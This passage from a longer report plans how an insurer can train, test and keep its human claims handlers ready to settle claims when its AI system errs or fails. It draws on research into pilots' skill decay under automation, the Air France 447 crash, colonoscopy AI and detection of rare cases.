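A set made only of rare disasters would teach trainees to expect disasters, as the X-ray experiments suggest, so some of the 120 should be ordinary claims that look strange. Trainees should not know which type they are getting. Working out what kind of claim it is is the hardest part, and they skip it if the folder is labelled "building work next door". Airlines have the same problem when pilots know which emergency the simulator will produce.

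Simulated cases are a poor way to teach basic facts. Fletcher describes four digital tutors that researchers tested on both concepts and basics, such as terms and simple procedures. The tutors raised scores by an average of 0.65 standard deviations on concepts and 0.08 on the basics, for which Fletcher recommends plain drill. The insurer can use a quiz to teach what an excess is, and keep the simulated cases for teaching judgement.

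#### When to give feedback

The two military projects withheld the answer while the learner was working. Sherlock's trainees saw the master's solution once they had finished, and the Digital Tutor never gave one. Very close guidance may make tutoring less effective. Fletcher reports a review by Kurt VanLehn in which tutors that commented on each step of a solution produced an average gain of 0.76 standard deviations, compared with 0.40 for tutors that guided learners through smaller parts of each step. Fletcher suggests this is because people have to think harder when they get less help.

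Worked examples can help complete beginners, but a trainee in the second or third year should decide a rare claim before seeing how others handled it, as with reserved claims. The insurer could then show how two experienced handlers dealt with it, since experts often reach a good answer in different ways and a single model solution might teach trainees to copy one person's habits. Twelve trainees would decide 720 cases a year, and a ten-minute discussion of each would take handlers 120 hours.

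#### How to space them

People remember things longer when they spread practice over time than when they do it all at once. The military evaluations offer little evidence on this, because the Navy tested its graduates within weeks of the end of the course. Skills for cases that arrive once a year are the kind people lose between uses, so the insurer should spread out the five cases of each type. It could give a trainee two in the first month, a third after three months and the others over the following year. The trainee should attempt each case again at least a year after the first attempt, with the names and amounts changed so that they don't simply recognise the answer.

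### Cases that nobody has seen

Every simulated case comes from something that has happened or that somebody imagined. The Digital Tutor's test used faults the Navy had on record, and Sherlock's faults came from experts who listed what could go wrong. Neither method can produce a fault that no one has thought of, and some of the insurer's novel exceptions will be like that.

A generative model can produce claims that no expert would think to write, such as one involving a shared driveway, a home battery and two policies that each exclude what the other covers. But if nobody knows how such a claim ought to end, nobody can tell the trainee whether the decision was right, and a model that invents an answer may teach a mistake. Trainers can still assess how the trainee handled the claim, by checking whether they noticed that no precedent fitted, found out how the battery works, asked the person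 most likely to know, and chose a decision that the insurer could reverse if it proved wrong, such as an interim payment.

The Sherlock result on unfamiliar equipment gives some reason to think this kind of skill can be taught through cases that people do understand. The trained technicians had never practised on that equipment, but they had learned how to narrow down a fault. They still did worse than the masters, so experience had taught the masters something that the simulated faults had not taught the technicians.

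The insurer can also familiarise all its handlers with new kinds of claim sooner. If the handler who decides the first claim for a new type of battery writes it up as a practice case within a week, including the dead ends, the other fifteen can work through it before the second such claim arrives. The insurer should mark the case as provisional until the outcome is known, because the first handler may have got it wrong.

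## Keeping qualified handlers able to take over

After trainees qualify, the insurer has to keep their skills from fading. Regular work will maintain most of these skills, because handlers estimate losses and answer insistent customers every week. But they could lose the ability to decide ordinary claims and rare exceptions, which they seldom or never do. They also get little practice at noticing problems unprompted, because the system has usually flagged a claim before they open it.

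### How fast unused skills fade

To measure skill decay, researchers train people to a set standard, test them, and test them again after a period without practice. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) pooled 53 articles that reported such tests. People had lost almost nothing within a day, but after more than a year they had lost 1.27 standard deviations on average (the abstract gives 1.4, which later writers often repeat). The average person then performed at about the 10th percentile of scores from the end of training.

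The average loss was larger after one to two weeks (1.5 standard deviations) than after one to three months (0.65), probably because studies with different gaps used different tasks. Only three sets of results covered gaps of more than a year, and 88 per cent of all the results came from laboratories. An employer can learn more from how the loss varied by kind of task and test than from how it varied with the length of the gap.

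| Kind of task or test | Average loss, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Thinking tasks | 1.15 |
| Physical tasks | 0.75 |
| Scored on accuracy | 1.00 |
| Scored on speed | 0.32 |
| Tested in the conditions in which people learned | 0.94 |
| Tested in different conditions | 2.07 |

Deciding claims is thinking work that an employer judges mainly by accuracy, and both traits make it prone to skill loss. Because speed holds up better than accuracy, a handler who goes back to ordinary claims after two years might work at nearly the old pace while making many more mistakes, and a department that monitors only handling times would miss them. The figure for different conditions comes from just four sets of results, but it is a reason to worry about outages, when handlers might have to work from spreadsheets and emails instead of the screens they learned on.

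*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis of 457 reports, found that people who stop using a movement skill lose half of what they gained from training in about six and a half months when measured by accuracy, and in 13 months when measured by speed. Thinking skills may fade sooner. In the dissertation behind that work, *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (2023), Tatel repeated an analysis by Arthur and colleagues, but on movement skills alone. He found a loss of 0.13 standard deviations in the first week, while they had found 1.01 across all kinds of skill. Tatel searched different databases, so the kind of skill may not explain the whole gap.

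Training for real jobs seems to last better. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* pooled 111 results and found an average loss of only 0.38 standard deviations, with no clear linear link to the time since training. The insurer therefore can't use a published curve to set the interval between refreshers. It can expect some loss within months and will have to measure how much.

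### Pilots who rarely fly by hand

Airline pilots are the closest comparison, because they have supervised automation for decades and researchers can safely switch it off in a simulator. In an experiment published in 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly by instruments, kept them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots could still scan the instruments and work the controls well, but they had become much worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations.

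Airline pilots fly often but leave much of the work to computers. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested sixteen airline pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying, in a Boeing 747-400 simulator at NASA. A second pilot working for the researchers sat beside each of them and carried out instructions but offered no advice.

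Their hand-flying skills were mostly intact, although only two of the sixteen pilots said they ever practised flying with neither the autopilot nor the flight director, a display that shows the pilot which way to steer. On the way to the airport, they missed 15 per cent of their assigned speeds by more than ten knots without either aid and 8 per cent on autopilot, a difference that could be due to chance. They had more trouble with partial automation. While climbing away from an abandoned landing, they missed 38 per cent of their speeds when they steered by the flight director with the engines on automatic, but 6 per cent when they flew without the flight director.

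Navigation was much worse. The researchers took away the flight computer and its map, and the pilots had to find their way by radio beacons. All sixteen had trained thoroughly in this, but none had practised it recently. Only one got through the arrival, the approach and the abandoned landing without a significant error. Nearly all could still tune the beacons, but they made errors because they stopped consulting the chart, lost track of where they were or did not work out what came next. Four failed to set the final approach course, three descended below the permitted minimum and six flew the wrong heading afterwards.

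Casner and colleagues then made instruments fail, having secretly disabled the system that warns pilots of such failures.

| What failed | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pilot's altimeter lagged | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% left their assigned height |
| The pilot's compass heading was off | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% left their assigned heading |
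| All airspeed readings were wrong | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% set off the stall warning |

The pilots almost always noticed that something was wrong, but about a third did not check a working altimeter or heading display elsewhere in the cockpit. All five who did not check the other altimeters left their assigned altitude. A claims handler might similarly remark that the system's estimate looks high and then approve it without opening a comparable claim.

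About every two minutes, the researchers also asked the pilots what they were thinking about. The pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20 per cent of the time when the computer was navigating and 5 per cent when it wasn't. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56). Casner and colleagues conclude that pilots may keep these skills if they follow closely what the computer is doing, but it could also be that weaker navigators find it harder to follow along. The experiment had sixteen volunteers and no record of how well they had once navigated, so it cannot measure how much skill each pilot lost, though all of them had learned to navigate without the computer and few could still do it without mistakes.

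Other studies found more damage to hand-flying itself. Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills?* describes a study in which 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres on instruments without automation. They flew all five below the standard for an American airline pilot's certificate, although they believed they were still highly skilled. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand, without a flight director, and measured how far they strayed from the ideal path. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, did worse than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance significantly better than total flying experience or time since flight school.

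These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured errors differently. Casner and colleagues counted an altitude error only beyond 300 feet, a looser limit than a licence examiner would accept, while Haslbeck and Hoermann measured small deviations. A pilot's flying could become less precise and still stay within the 300-foot limit. Airlines did not assign the pilots to long-haul or short-haul fleets at random, so some of the difference between the fleets may reflect which pilots end up in each. Still, the finding on recent practice should worry an employer that relies on its veterans to step in when the system fails. A handler who settled 40,000 ordinary claims before 2024 and none since may be less useful in an outage than a second-year trainee who decides some every week.

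### Air France 447

The loss of Air France flight 447 on 1 June 2009 did more than any other crash to make regulators worry about manual flying. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people aboard. In a storm off Brazil, ice crystals probably blocked the three probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the co-pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude without reliable speed readings.

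The French investigation bureau, the BEA, found in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) that the pilots did not apply the drill for unreliable airspeed. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, they made excessive roll inputs and a sharp nose-up input. The stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither mentioned it. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift, so the pilot has to lower the nose. The Independent reported that the aircraft fell for more than three minutes. Everyone on board died. In a passage quoted in FlightGlobal's *David Learmount discusses the AF447 crash*, the BEA attributed the excessive inputs to startle and emotional shock when the autopilot disconnected, and said that a lack of training in the delicate handling needed at high altitude had made matters worse.

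The investigators' findings on AF447 point at least as much to a skill the co-pilots had never been taught as to the faded skills that are often blamed. The co-pilots had no training in flying manually at high altitude, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *AF447 Report Triggers Alarm Bells* (2011), and the BEA's first new recommendation was to train pilots in that and in recovering from stalls. More routine hand-flying at low altitude would not necessarily have taught them this skill. *Structural Redesign of Pilot Training for Aviation Safety in Automated Aircraft* (Petitt, 2018) makes a related argument about recent accidents in general, that pilots' lack of understanding may be a bigger problem than loss of flying skill.

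Casner's third failure, in which all the airspeed readings were wrong, resembled the one on flight 447. Fifteen of his sixteen pilots followed the false readings until the stall warning went off. Fourteen then correctly lowered the nose, but only five added thrust, and half of the pilots set off the warning four or more times before they resolved the problem. They were experienced, rested and sitting in a simulator where they expected some kind of test. Their results make it harder to blame the flight 447 crash on two unusually poor pilots.

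In the accident, the automation stopped when its inputs became unreliable, so the people who took over had bad information as well as little practice. The same could happen at a claims desk, though less suddenly. An insurer's system might fail in the week after a flood, when photographs arrive mislabelled and repair prices have doubled.

### Why rehearsing the emergency is not enough

American aviation rules require an airline captain to pass a proficiency check every twelve months and to have another check or a simulator training session in between, although many airlines follow approved alternative programmes. European rules set a standard interval of six months between the airline's own checks. Both sets of rules also require pilots to have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, which they can do in a simulator.

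Rules on how recently a person must have practiced reflect research on skill decay. Casner and colleagues point out that American private pilots can go almost two years without flying and still be allowed to fly alone in clear weather, but they lose the right to fly by instruments, which takes more thought, after only six months.

Hand-flying in normal service is harder to arrange. The US Federal Aviation Administration encourages it, but Petitt notes that international flying offers few opportunities. Long-haul crews of three or four pilots share a handful of landings a month. Haslbeck and Hoermann therefore suggest that airlines let crews alternate between long-haul and short-haul flying, or give long-haul crews extra training in manual skills.

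Since the Air France crash, regulators have also added training for the problems that crew faced. Since 2019, U.S. airlines have had to give pilots simulator practice in recovering from a full stall and in flying by hand without reliable airspeed readings. European rules require upset prevention and recovery training, which teaches pilots to avoid and recover from extreme attitudes and speeds.

Annual practice can still leave pilots unprepared if they know what is coming. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Casner, Geven and Williams gave 18 airline pilots three emergencies that they regularly rehearse, including a stall and an engine failure on take-off. The pilots responded appropriately and much alike when the emergencies came as they usually do in training, but their responses were less appropriate and varied widely when the same emergencies came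 unexpectedly, as they might in flight. The pilots had practised carrying out the response far more than recognising when to use it. This may be why the seven pilots in the 2014 experiment who sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings in recurrent training handled the instrument failures no better than the other nine.

In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events*, Landman, van Oorschot and colleagues (2018) tested unpredictable, varied practice as a remedy. Twenty airline pilots learned to handle engine and rudder failures in a simulated light twin-propeller aircraft, a type largely unfamiliar to them. All flew fourteen practice runs with the same kinds of failure. Ten knew beforehand which failure to expect and flew the same versions repeatedly, one type after another. The other ten knew only that something would go wrong at the start of each new pair of runs, and the order, wind, timing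 and failed side kept changing.

The main test took place at a different airport, with a short runway and a line of trees to clear. One engine lost most of its power soon after the start of the take-off run, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. The pilots had practised each failure separately but never the landing that the combination required. Those whose practice had been unpredictable understood the problem better and performed better. They had also been slower to identify failures during practice, so a trainer who judged the two methods by how smoothly the sessions went would have chosen the less effective one.

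The experiment had only ten pilots in each group and tested them straight after practice. The benefit also seems to have been specific to the kind of problem they practised. When the researchers surprised both groups with an unrelated fault, an airspeed reading that slowly drifted away from the true speed, they found no significant difference. So small an experiment could have missed one, but it would be unwise to expect varied practice in one kind of problem to make people better at surprises in general. The insurer would need to vary practice across the kinds of claim it worries about.

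Some airlines have redesigned their checks along these lines, and European rules now let approved airlines replace traditional checks with evidence-based training. Instructors choose scenarios using data on accidents, incidents and earlier training, rather than working through a fixed list of manoeuvres. They assess broader abilities such as problem-solving and workload management. A session usually opens with a realistic flight that the crew has not rehearsed, and later training focuses on what went badly.

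### Doctors who went back to working alone

Newer evidence on what happens to skilled people after AI arrives comes from doctors who perform colonoscopies. In a colonoscopy, the doctor looks through the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres began using AI that marks possible growths on the screen. After that, the date of a patient's examination determined whether the doctor had AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the change with those done without AI in the three months after it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

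Before AI was introduced, the Polish doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent). Afterwards, when working without it, they found at least one in 145 of 648 patients (22.4 per cent). The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The doctors' unaided work appeared to get worse within three months, which would be alarmingly fast for such experienced people.

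Critics have offered other explanations. Patients in the two periods may have differed in ways nobody recorded. The centres also did more colonoscopies in the later period (1,382, including those with AI, up from 795), and hurried or tired doctors may find fewer growths. The study included no comparable centres without AI to show what would have happened anyway.

Even if AI caused the drop, disuse is an unlikely reason. The doctors still did 648 examinations without AI in those three months, about 34 each, compared with 42 before, and people rarely lose a well-practised skill by doing a fifth less of it. More plausibly, they got used to the software pointing things out and searched less thoroughly when it was off, much as the pilots' thoughts wandered when the computer was navigating. If so, setting aside some unaided cases would not be enough, since the doctors already had plenty. They would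 also need feedback on those cases, because a doctor who misses a growth doesn't find out at the time.

By contrast, the customer-support agents in the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues got faster at working alone, but those who gained most were novices with much to learn. The evidence from both settings covers only months, so the insurer can't use it to predict what a handler will be like after five years.

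### A schedule for sixteen handlers

Even with practice, the handlers could not replace the AI system during a long outage. The system settles 380,000 claims a year, or about 1,520 on each of 250 working days. The sixteen handlers together have 80 hours a day for casework, enough to settle 480 ordinary claims at ten minutes each if they postpone every exception. The twelve trainees could settle another 360. Together they would cover little more than half of the daily claims, so the insurer needs a plan for which claims to handle first, and handlers need practice in applying it.

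The insurer could apply the pilots' recency rule to rare exceptions. A handler who had not decided a real claim of a particular type in the past six months would work through a simulated one from the set of 120 prepared cases. If each of the 24 types is as rare as claims for damage from a neighbour's building work, a handler has a 54 per cent chance (e^−0.625) of not meeting a given type in six months, so each handler would need about 13 simulated cases every half-year.

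The insurer could reproduce the effect of Landman's unpredictable practice by planting one old, unlabelled claim a month in each handler's normal queue. A colleague would play the customer and the builder if the handler rang them. The system's assessment should be wrong in only about half of these claims, so that handlers don't come to expect an error in every odd file. Handlers should know that the insurer plants claims, and managers should use the results to choose training rather than to punish people.

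| Activity | Hours per handler a year | Hours for sixteen |
|---|---|---|
| Eight ordinary claims a month, decided before seeing the system's answer | 16 | 256 |
| Simulated rare claims, about 26 a year | 26 | 416 |
| One planted claim a month | 12 | 192 |
| Two half-days working without the system | 8 | 128 |
| Half an hour a month going over results with a colleague | 6 | 96 |
| Preparing twelve planted claims | – | 60 |
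| **Total** | **68** | **1,148** |

The total is 5.7 per cent of the handlers' 20,000 case-hours, or about nine-tenths of one person's year. The insurer has only as many handlers as its exceptions require, so it would have to employ a seventeenth handler. Otherwise managers will cut the practice first in a busy month and, as Gan and Gan's model predicts, will see less reason to restore it as the system improves.

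If money is short, the insurer should cut the ordinary claims first. Its trainees already maintain that skill in the department, and the handlers who check trainees' decisions see plenty of ordinary claims, though checking an answer takes less thought than producing one. Sharing the checking among all sixteen handlers would preserve some of the benefit at no extra cost. The insurer should cut the planted claims last, because only they test whether a handler notices a problem nobody has pointed out, which is where Casner's pilots and perhaps the Polish doctors fell short.

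The six-month rule is a guess that the insurer can revise using evidence. The rare claims would produce about 410 results a year, each with a record of how long ago that handler last decided a claim of the same type. If handlers who last saw one eleven months ago do as well as those who saw one more recently, the interval can lengthen to a year for that type. If accuracy on claims involving two insurers, for example, drops after three months, the insurer should shorten the interval for those claims only.

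## Deciding when a trainee is ready

At some point the insurer has to let a trainee decide exceptions without anyone checking first. It could sign trainees off after a fixed amount of work, such as four years or 3,000 exceptions, or once tests show they can do the job. Years and cases are easy to count, but people learn at different speeds and meet different cases. A test measures what a person can do, provided it resembles the job and has enough cases to distinguish skill from luck. Aviation regulators adopted both approaches within a few years of each other, and researchers have compared the pilots who qualified under each.

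### Fifteen hundred hours

On 12 February 2009, a Colgan Air turboprop stalled on its approach to Buffalo, New York, and crashed, killing 50 people. Congress responded in 2010 with a law on pilot qualifications, which the FAA implemented through *Pilot Certification and Qualification Requirements for Air Carrier Operations* (2013). Regional airlines had often hired first officers, the second pilots in the cockpit, with as little as 250 hours of flying. First officers now need an airline transport pilot certificate, which normally requires 1,500 hours. Military pilots can qualify with 750, and graduates of approved aviation degrees with 1,000 or 1,250, depending on the degree.

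The 1,500-hour rule would not have kept Colgan's crew out of the cockpit. The first officer had 2,244 hours, according to an Aviation Week editorial against the rule, *ALPA Misleads On Safety, And It’s Hurting US Small Community Service*, and the captain had more. The editorial adds that almost every other country requires about 250 hours.

ALPA, the pilots' union that campaigned for the rule, defends it on its safety record. Perkinson (2026), writing for the union in *How the 1,500-Hour Rule Transformed Airline Safety*, says that American airline accidents killed nearly 1,100 people in the 20 years before the law, and that the fatality rate fell by 99.8 per cent between 2010 and 2024. The same law brought in better pilot records, training in recovering from upsets and stricter limits on duty hours. Airlines did not have to comply with the hours rule until August 2013, partway through that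 period, which ends just before two accidents in 2025. The fatality rate did fall, but these figures don't separate the effect of the extra hours from that of the other changes.

The Pilot Source Studies cover the narrower question of how newly hired first officers get through their airline's training. For the fourth, *Pilot Source Study 2018*, Smith, Smith and colleagues (2020) collected the records of 9,776 pilots hired by five regional airlines since 2015. Of those no longer in training, 89 per cent had completed it, but the rate was 95.7 per cent for pilots with 750 to 999 flight hours and 94.0 per cent for those with 1,000 to 1,500. Pilots with 1,500 hours or fewer also needed fewer extra training sessions. Whether new pilots then needed an unusually long period of supervised passenger flying depended on the number of official flight tests they had failed earlier in their careers, not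 on their total hours.

This doesn't mean that extra hours make pilots worse. Pilots can only be hired with fewer than 1,500 hours if they come from the armed forces or an approved degree, and many of the others were older people returning to flying or changing career. Completion fell from 94.6 per cent among those hired within five years of graduating to about half among those hired more than 30 years after. The study also included no pilots with 250 hours, because the law had already excluded them. The two studies of pilots hired before the law had conflicting results. Pilots with 501 to 1,000 hours needed the least extra training in the 2010 study but more than others in the 2012 study.

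ALPA told a Senate committee in 2017 that research led by Guy Smith had reached the flawed conclusion that experience does not predict competence. Smith replied in *Questions for the Record* (2017) that the studies had measured only performance in training, not experience or competence. He said that 1,500 hours was an arbitrary number and that hours were a good indicator only when combined with the right education and background. ALPA had also complained about who paid for the research. Smith replied that no money had come from regional airlines or their association, although the 2018 study lists both among its sponsors. Both sides have something to gain, since regional airlines want more applicants and a union's members benefit when qualified pilots are scarce.

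The Regional Airline Association (RAA) argues that pilots building up hours rarely meet ice, storms or stalls, and are out of practice by the time an airline hires them. Another hour of flying in clear weather, like a four-hundredth cracked windscreen, is routine work that gives little practice with exceptions. Flight 447's co-pilots had plenty of hours, but no training in the kind of flying they suddenly had to do.

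### What a competence claim has to prove

In 2022 Republic Airways, one of the five airlines in the 2018 study, asked to hire graduates of its own flying school with 750 hours, as if they were military pilots. It described careful selection, staged tests and continuous monitoring. FAA's *Denial of Exemption* (2022) rejected the request, partly because of weaknesses in the evidence. Republic had shown that graduates of its school did better than other new hires, but the comparison ignored differences in education, recent flying and total hours. The results also came from graduates of the existing course, whose hours had not been halved.

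The insurer would make the same mistake if it cut its course from four years to two because its current trainees do well. Evidence about a shorter course has to come from people who took it. Republic could not easily get such evidence without permission to run the course, but an insurer can put two trainees on a shorter course and keep checking their decisions.

ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, created the multi-crew pilot licence in 2006 for people who go straight from flying school to a first officer's job at an airline. Flight Safety Foundation explains that trainers begin by analysing that job in detail, then set benchmarks for each part and assess trainees against them throughout the course. Trainees practise as a two-person crew, largely in simulators, and need at least 240 hours, including simulator time.

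*Bright Prospects* (Rosenkrans, 2014) reports ICAO's first results from 586 trainees. They averaged 286 hours of training, apparently about 85 of them in real aircraft. Every school had a pass rate of 100 per cent except one, which had 98 per cent. But ICAO had not asked how many people dropped out, and airlines had selected the trainees very carefully. *Timely Refinements* (Rosenkrans, 2014) reports that Lufthansa accepted only about 9 per cent of applicants.

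The new licence mostly moves practice on the real job to after the course. These pilots then flew an average of 105 line flights before their airline considered them fully qualified. Some needed about 70 flights and one needed 281. At about an hour and a half each, 105 flights come to nearly 160 hours, with the trainee at the controls for about half of that time. In the American study, new hires averaged 38 hours of supervised passenger flying. A short course followed by long supervision could suit the insurer, because trainees would start useful work earlier while a handler still saw their decisions.

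Pilots' organisations have pointed out gaps in the early results. IFALPA, an international federation of pilots' unions, wanted researchers to follow graduates until they became captains. It also defended solo flying, because people learn differently when they alone are responsible for their safety. FlightGlobal reported that the European Cockpit Association accepted the course's way of defining and monitoring skills as completely sound, but said there was no proof that the course shows who could become a captain. Some graduates also had trouble on the radio, where real controllers did not keep to the phrases the graduates had practised. A trainee who has argued only with a chatbot customer may have similar trouble with real customers.

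Newer evidence partly answers the worry about flying skill. Balkan, Soran and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantitative Analysis of the Impact of Traditional vs. MPL*, compared flight recordings from 123 first officers with the new licence and 251 with traditional training at one airline over 15 months. The first group had fewer hard landings and fewer long touchdowns. The researchers compared 24 measures, so chance alone would produce about one significant difference. After correcting for this, the difference in long touchdowns remains significant, but the difference in hard landings does not. The airline also did not assign pilots to the two routes at random.

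On this evidence, the insurer should rely mainly on tests, with a modest minimum number of cases as a safeguard. A department short of handlers can quietly lower the pass mark of its own test, but a minimum is harder to relax. Some employers will still look for a way around it. SkyWest, for example, set up a subsidiary that flies 30-seat aircraft under commuter airline rules, which do not include the 1,500-hour minimum.

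### How many cases a test needs

Radiology regulators also set minimum caseloads. American rules require a radiologist to read 240 mammograms under supervision before reading them independently, and then at least 960 every two years. Several European programmes recommend 5,000 a year, about ten times as many. With five cancers in every thousand women screened, a radiologist on the American minimum would see two or three cancers a year, and one on the European minimum about 25. Apart from any effect on skill, a higher minimum makes skill easier to measure. A radiologist who sees two cancers a year and misses one may be unskilled or unlucky, and it would take many years to tell which.

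To estimate an exception handler's success rate *p* to within a margin *d* with 95 per cent confidence, a tester needs about 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *d*² cases. If a trainee gets about 90 per cent right and the margin is five percentage points, the tester needs 3.84 × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.0025, or 139 cases.

A trainee with a perfect score may still fail more often than people expect. Someone who fails one case in twenty on average has a 4.6 per cent chance of getting 60 right in a row (0.95⁶⁰), so 60 cases without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of about 5 per cent. As a rule of thumb, the highest plausible failure rate after a run with no failures is three divided by the number of cases.

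Suppose the insurer wants handlers who get 90 per cent of exceptions right and sets the pass mark at 85 per cent to allow for bad luck.

| Cases in the test | Right answers needed | Chance that a 90% trainee passes | Chance that an 80% trainee passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17 | 87% | 41% |
| 60 | 51 | 93% | 21% |
| 139 | 119 | 96% | 6% |

A final exam of 20 exceptions would take two or three days, and the insurer would still sign off two in five of the trainees it wants to hold back. An exam of 139 exceptions would take 139 hours, about a ninth of a trainee's year. Trainees already decide real exceptions, so the insurer can use a random sample of those from the last six months instead. Older decisions are weak evidence of what a trainee can do now.

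Two handlers should mark each sampled decision without seeing each other's mark. If they disagree about the right answer, the insurer can't fairly count the case as a mistake, but it can still judge whether the trainee asked the right people and gave sensible reasons. Qualified handlers should take the same test as trainees. If they average 86 per cent, either a 90 per cent target for trainees is too high or the questions are bad.

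### Testing for rare cases

A random sample of real work will contain almost none of the 24 rare types of exception for which the insurer prepared practice cases, and testing a trainee reliably on each type would take too many cases to be feasible. For example, if a trainee decided five claims about neighbours' building work and got all five right, the true failure rate on such claims could still be as high as 45 per cent (the 95 per cent upper confidence limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/5)).

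The insurer can instead test whether the trainee handles rare claims in general. A set of 48 claims, two of each type, would give a fair estimate, though it would not reveal a weakness in any single type. The claims must differ from the 120 in the training set, or the test will measure memory. At ten hours each, they would take 480 hours to prepare, and the insurer would have to replace some every year because trainees talk to one another. It could save some of that time by reserving one prepared case of each type for the test from the start.

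A high score can hide a dangerous mistake. A trainee who handles 44 out of 48 claims correctly may have refused to pay for emergency accommodation after a fire, leaving a family with nowhere to sleep. The insurer should list a few such errors in advance and treat any of them as a reason for more training, whatever the score. Because one error can be bad luck, the trainee should get a second attempt on different claims.

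### Why people miss what they rarely see

People who do well on a test full of cases that are rare at work may still miss those cases on the job. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe, a psychologist at Harvard Medical School, and his colleagues, volunteers searched cluttered images for a tool. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when one image in a hundred did. Later experiments by the same group on this "prevalence effect" suggested that the volunteers could still see the tools as well as before, but had become readier to say that there was nothing there.

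Radiologists also miss more cancers when few of the mammograms they read show cancer. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in one session, with cancer in half of them, they missed 12 per cent. An exam with that many cancers would have made these radiologists look much better than they were in the clinic.

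To train and test screeners, airports use software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real passengers' bags. After the screener responds or fails to respond, the software reveals that the threat was fake. Screeners see threats more often than they otherwise would and get immediate feedback, and managers get a detection rate for each person. The method needs a large library of images, because screeners may learn to recognise a small one.

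Under a scheme called PERFORMS, breast screening readers across Britain judge the same sets of 60 difficult cases with known outcomes, and each can compare their results with everyone else's. A low score therefore can't be blamed on harder cases. But the readers know they are taking a test and expect to find cancers, so the sets cannot measure the prevalence effect.

The insurer already plants claims in handlers' queues. It could also have trainees and qualified handlers decide the same 48 rare claims to see who needs help. Wolfe's group found that short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback kept people alert for a while afterwards. A handler about to check a long run of routine decisions could therefore start with ten old claims, half of them decided wrongly.

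### Spotting wrong AI output, and working without it

As in the Turkish school, good results with the AI system running are weak evidence of what a trainee can do alone. Before signing off a trainee, the insurer should therefore test separately whether they notice when the system is wrong and whether they can settle claims when it is off.

For the first test, the insurer could plant claims in trainees' queues, as it does in handlers' queues. If the system's assessment of a planted claim is wrong, the claim should appear to have been referred for another reason, such as its size, because a label reading "suspected AI error" would give the answer away. In a £40,000 fire claim, for example, the system might have counted the furniture twice or applied last year's policy. The errors should vary, and some should come from real mistakes the system has made.

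As with the handlers' planted claims, the assessment should be right in about half of the trainee's, but here the correct assessments should look odd. The insurer should record how many wrong assessments the trainee catches and how many right ones the trainee overturns. If it planted 40 of each over the last eighteen months of training, a trainee who caught all 40 errors might still have a true miss rate of up to about 7 per cent. That rate is higher than the insurer would like, but the results are far better than no evidence.

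In the second test, the trainee handles a block of claims without the system's figures, summaries or suggested letters. Sixty ordinary claims at 15 minutes each would take 15 hours. The block should also include some exceptions, and the trainee should work with the spreadsheets and email that the department would use in an outage. A trainee who gets 92 per cent right with the system and 70 per cent without it is probably relying on it, and needs more reserved claims before moving on. Somebody has to be in the room to make sure the trainee doesn't use another chatbot.

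Someone other than the trainee's own preceptor should run these tests. A preceptor who has spent two years with a trainee will want them to pass, and so will a manager with a vacancy to fill.

### Independence by degrees

Sign-off can be gradual. Medical schools increasingly use an idea that Olle ten Cate, a Dutch researcher in medical education, proposed in 2005. Supervisors decide, for each part of the job, how much a trainee can do alone. The insurer could adapt his scale as follows.

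| Stage | What the trainee does | When a handler looks |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | Writes down a decision, then hears what the handler decided and why | Throughout |
| Supervised | Decides the claim, thinking aloud | During the decision |
| Checked before | Decides alone and drafts the letter | Before the customer hears |
| Checked after | Decides and tells the customer | Within a week, for a sample |
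| Unsupervised | Decides and answers for the result | Through planted claims and audits |

The insurer should set a trainee's level of supervision separately for each kind of exception. After two years, a trainee might handle insistent customers unsupervised, have a handler check their decisions on large losses before the letter goes out, and still only observe novel claims. The insurer should first let trainees act alone on decisions where mistakes are small and reversible, such as payments under £2,000.

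Moving people on too slowly also has drawbacks. A former instructor at Republic's school objected to its request, saying that the fast-paced course left students no room to make their own decisions and learn from mistakes. If a handler corrects every letter before it goes out, a trainee never finds out what happens when a customer receives a bad one.

### Recognising an early sign-off

Customers' complaints and reopened claims are the clearest evidence that a handler was not ready, but they may take months to arrive. Managers can look for earlier signs in how a new handler works. Some unready handlers order needless assessors' reports or send too many claims to colleagues. Others never ask for help, which is more worrying if their claims are as difficult as everyone else's. A handler who almost always agrees with the system may be approving its assessments without checking them, and managers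 can use the planted claims to find out.

None of these signs is conclusive alone, since a slow handler may just be careful. The insurer should review 139 of the roughly 1,250 exceptions a new handler decides in the first year, which takes about 23 hours at ten minutes each. If the review finds a weakness in one kind of claim, the handler can go back a stage for that kind only. Managers should treat going back a stage as normal, or handlers will hide the claims they find difficult.

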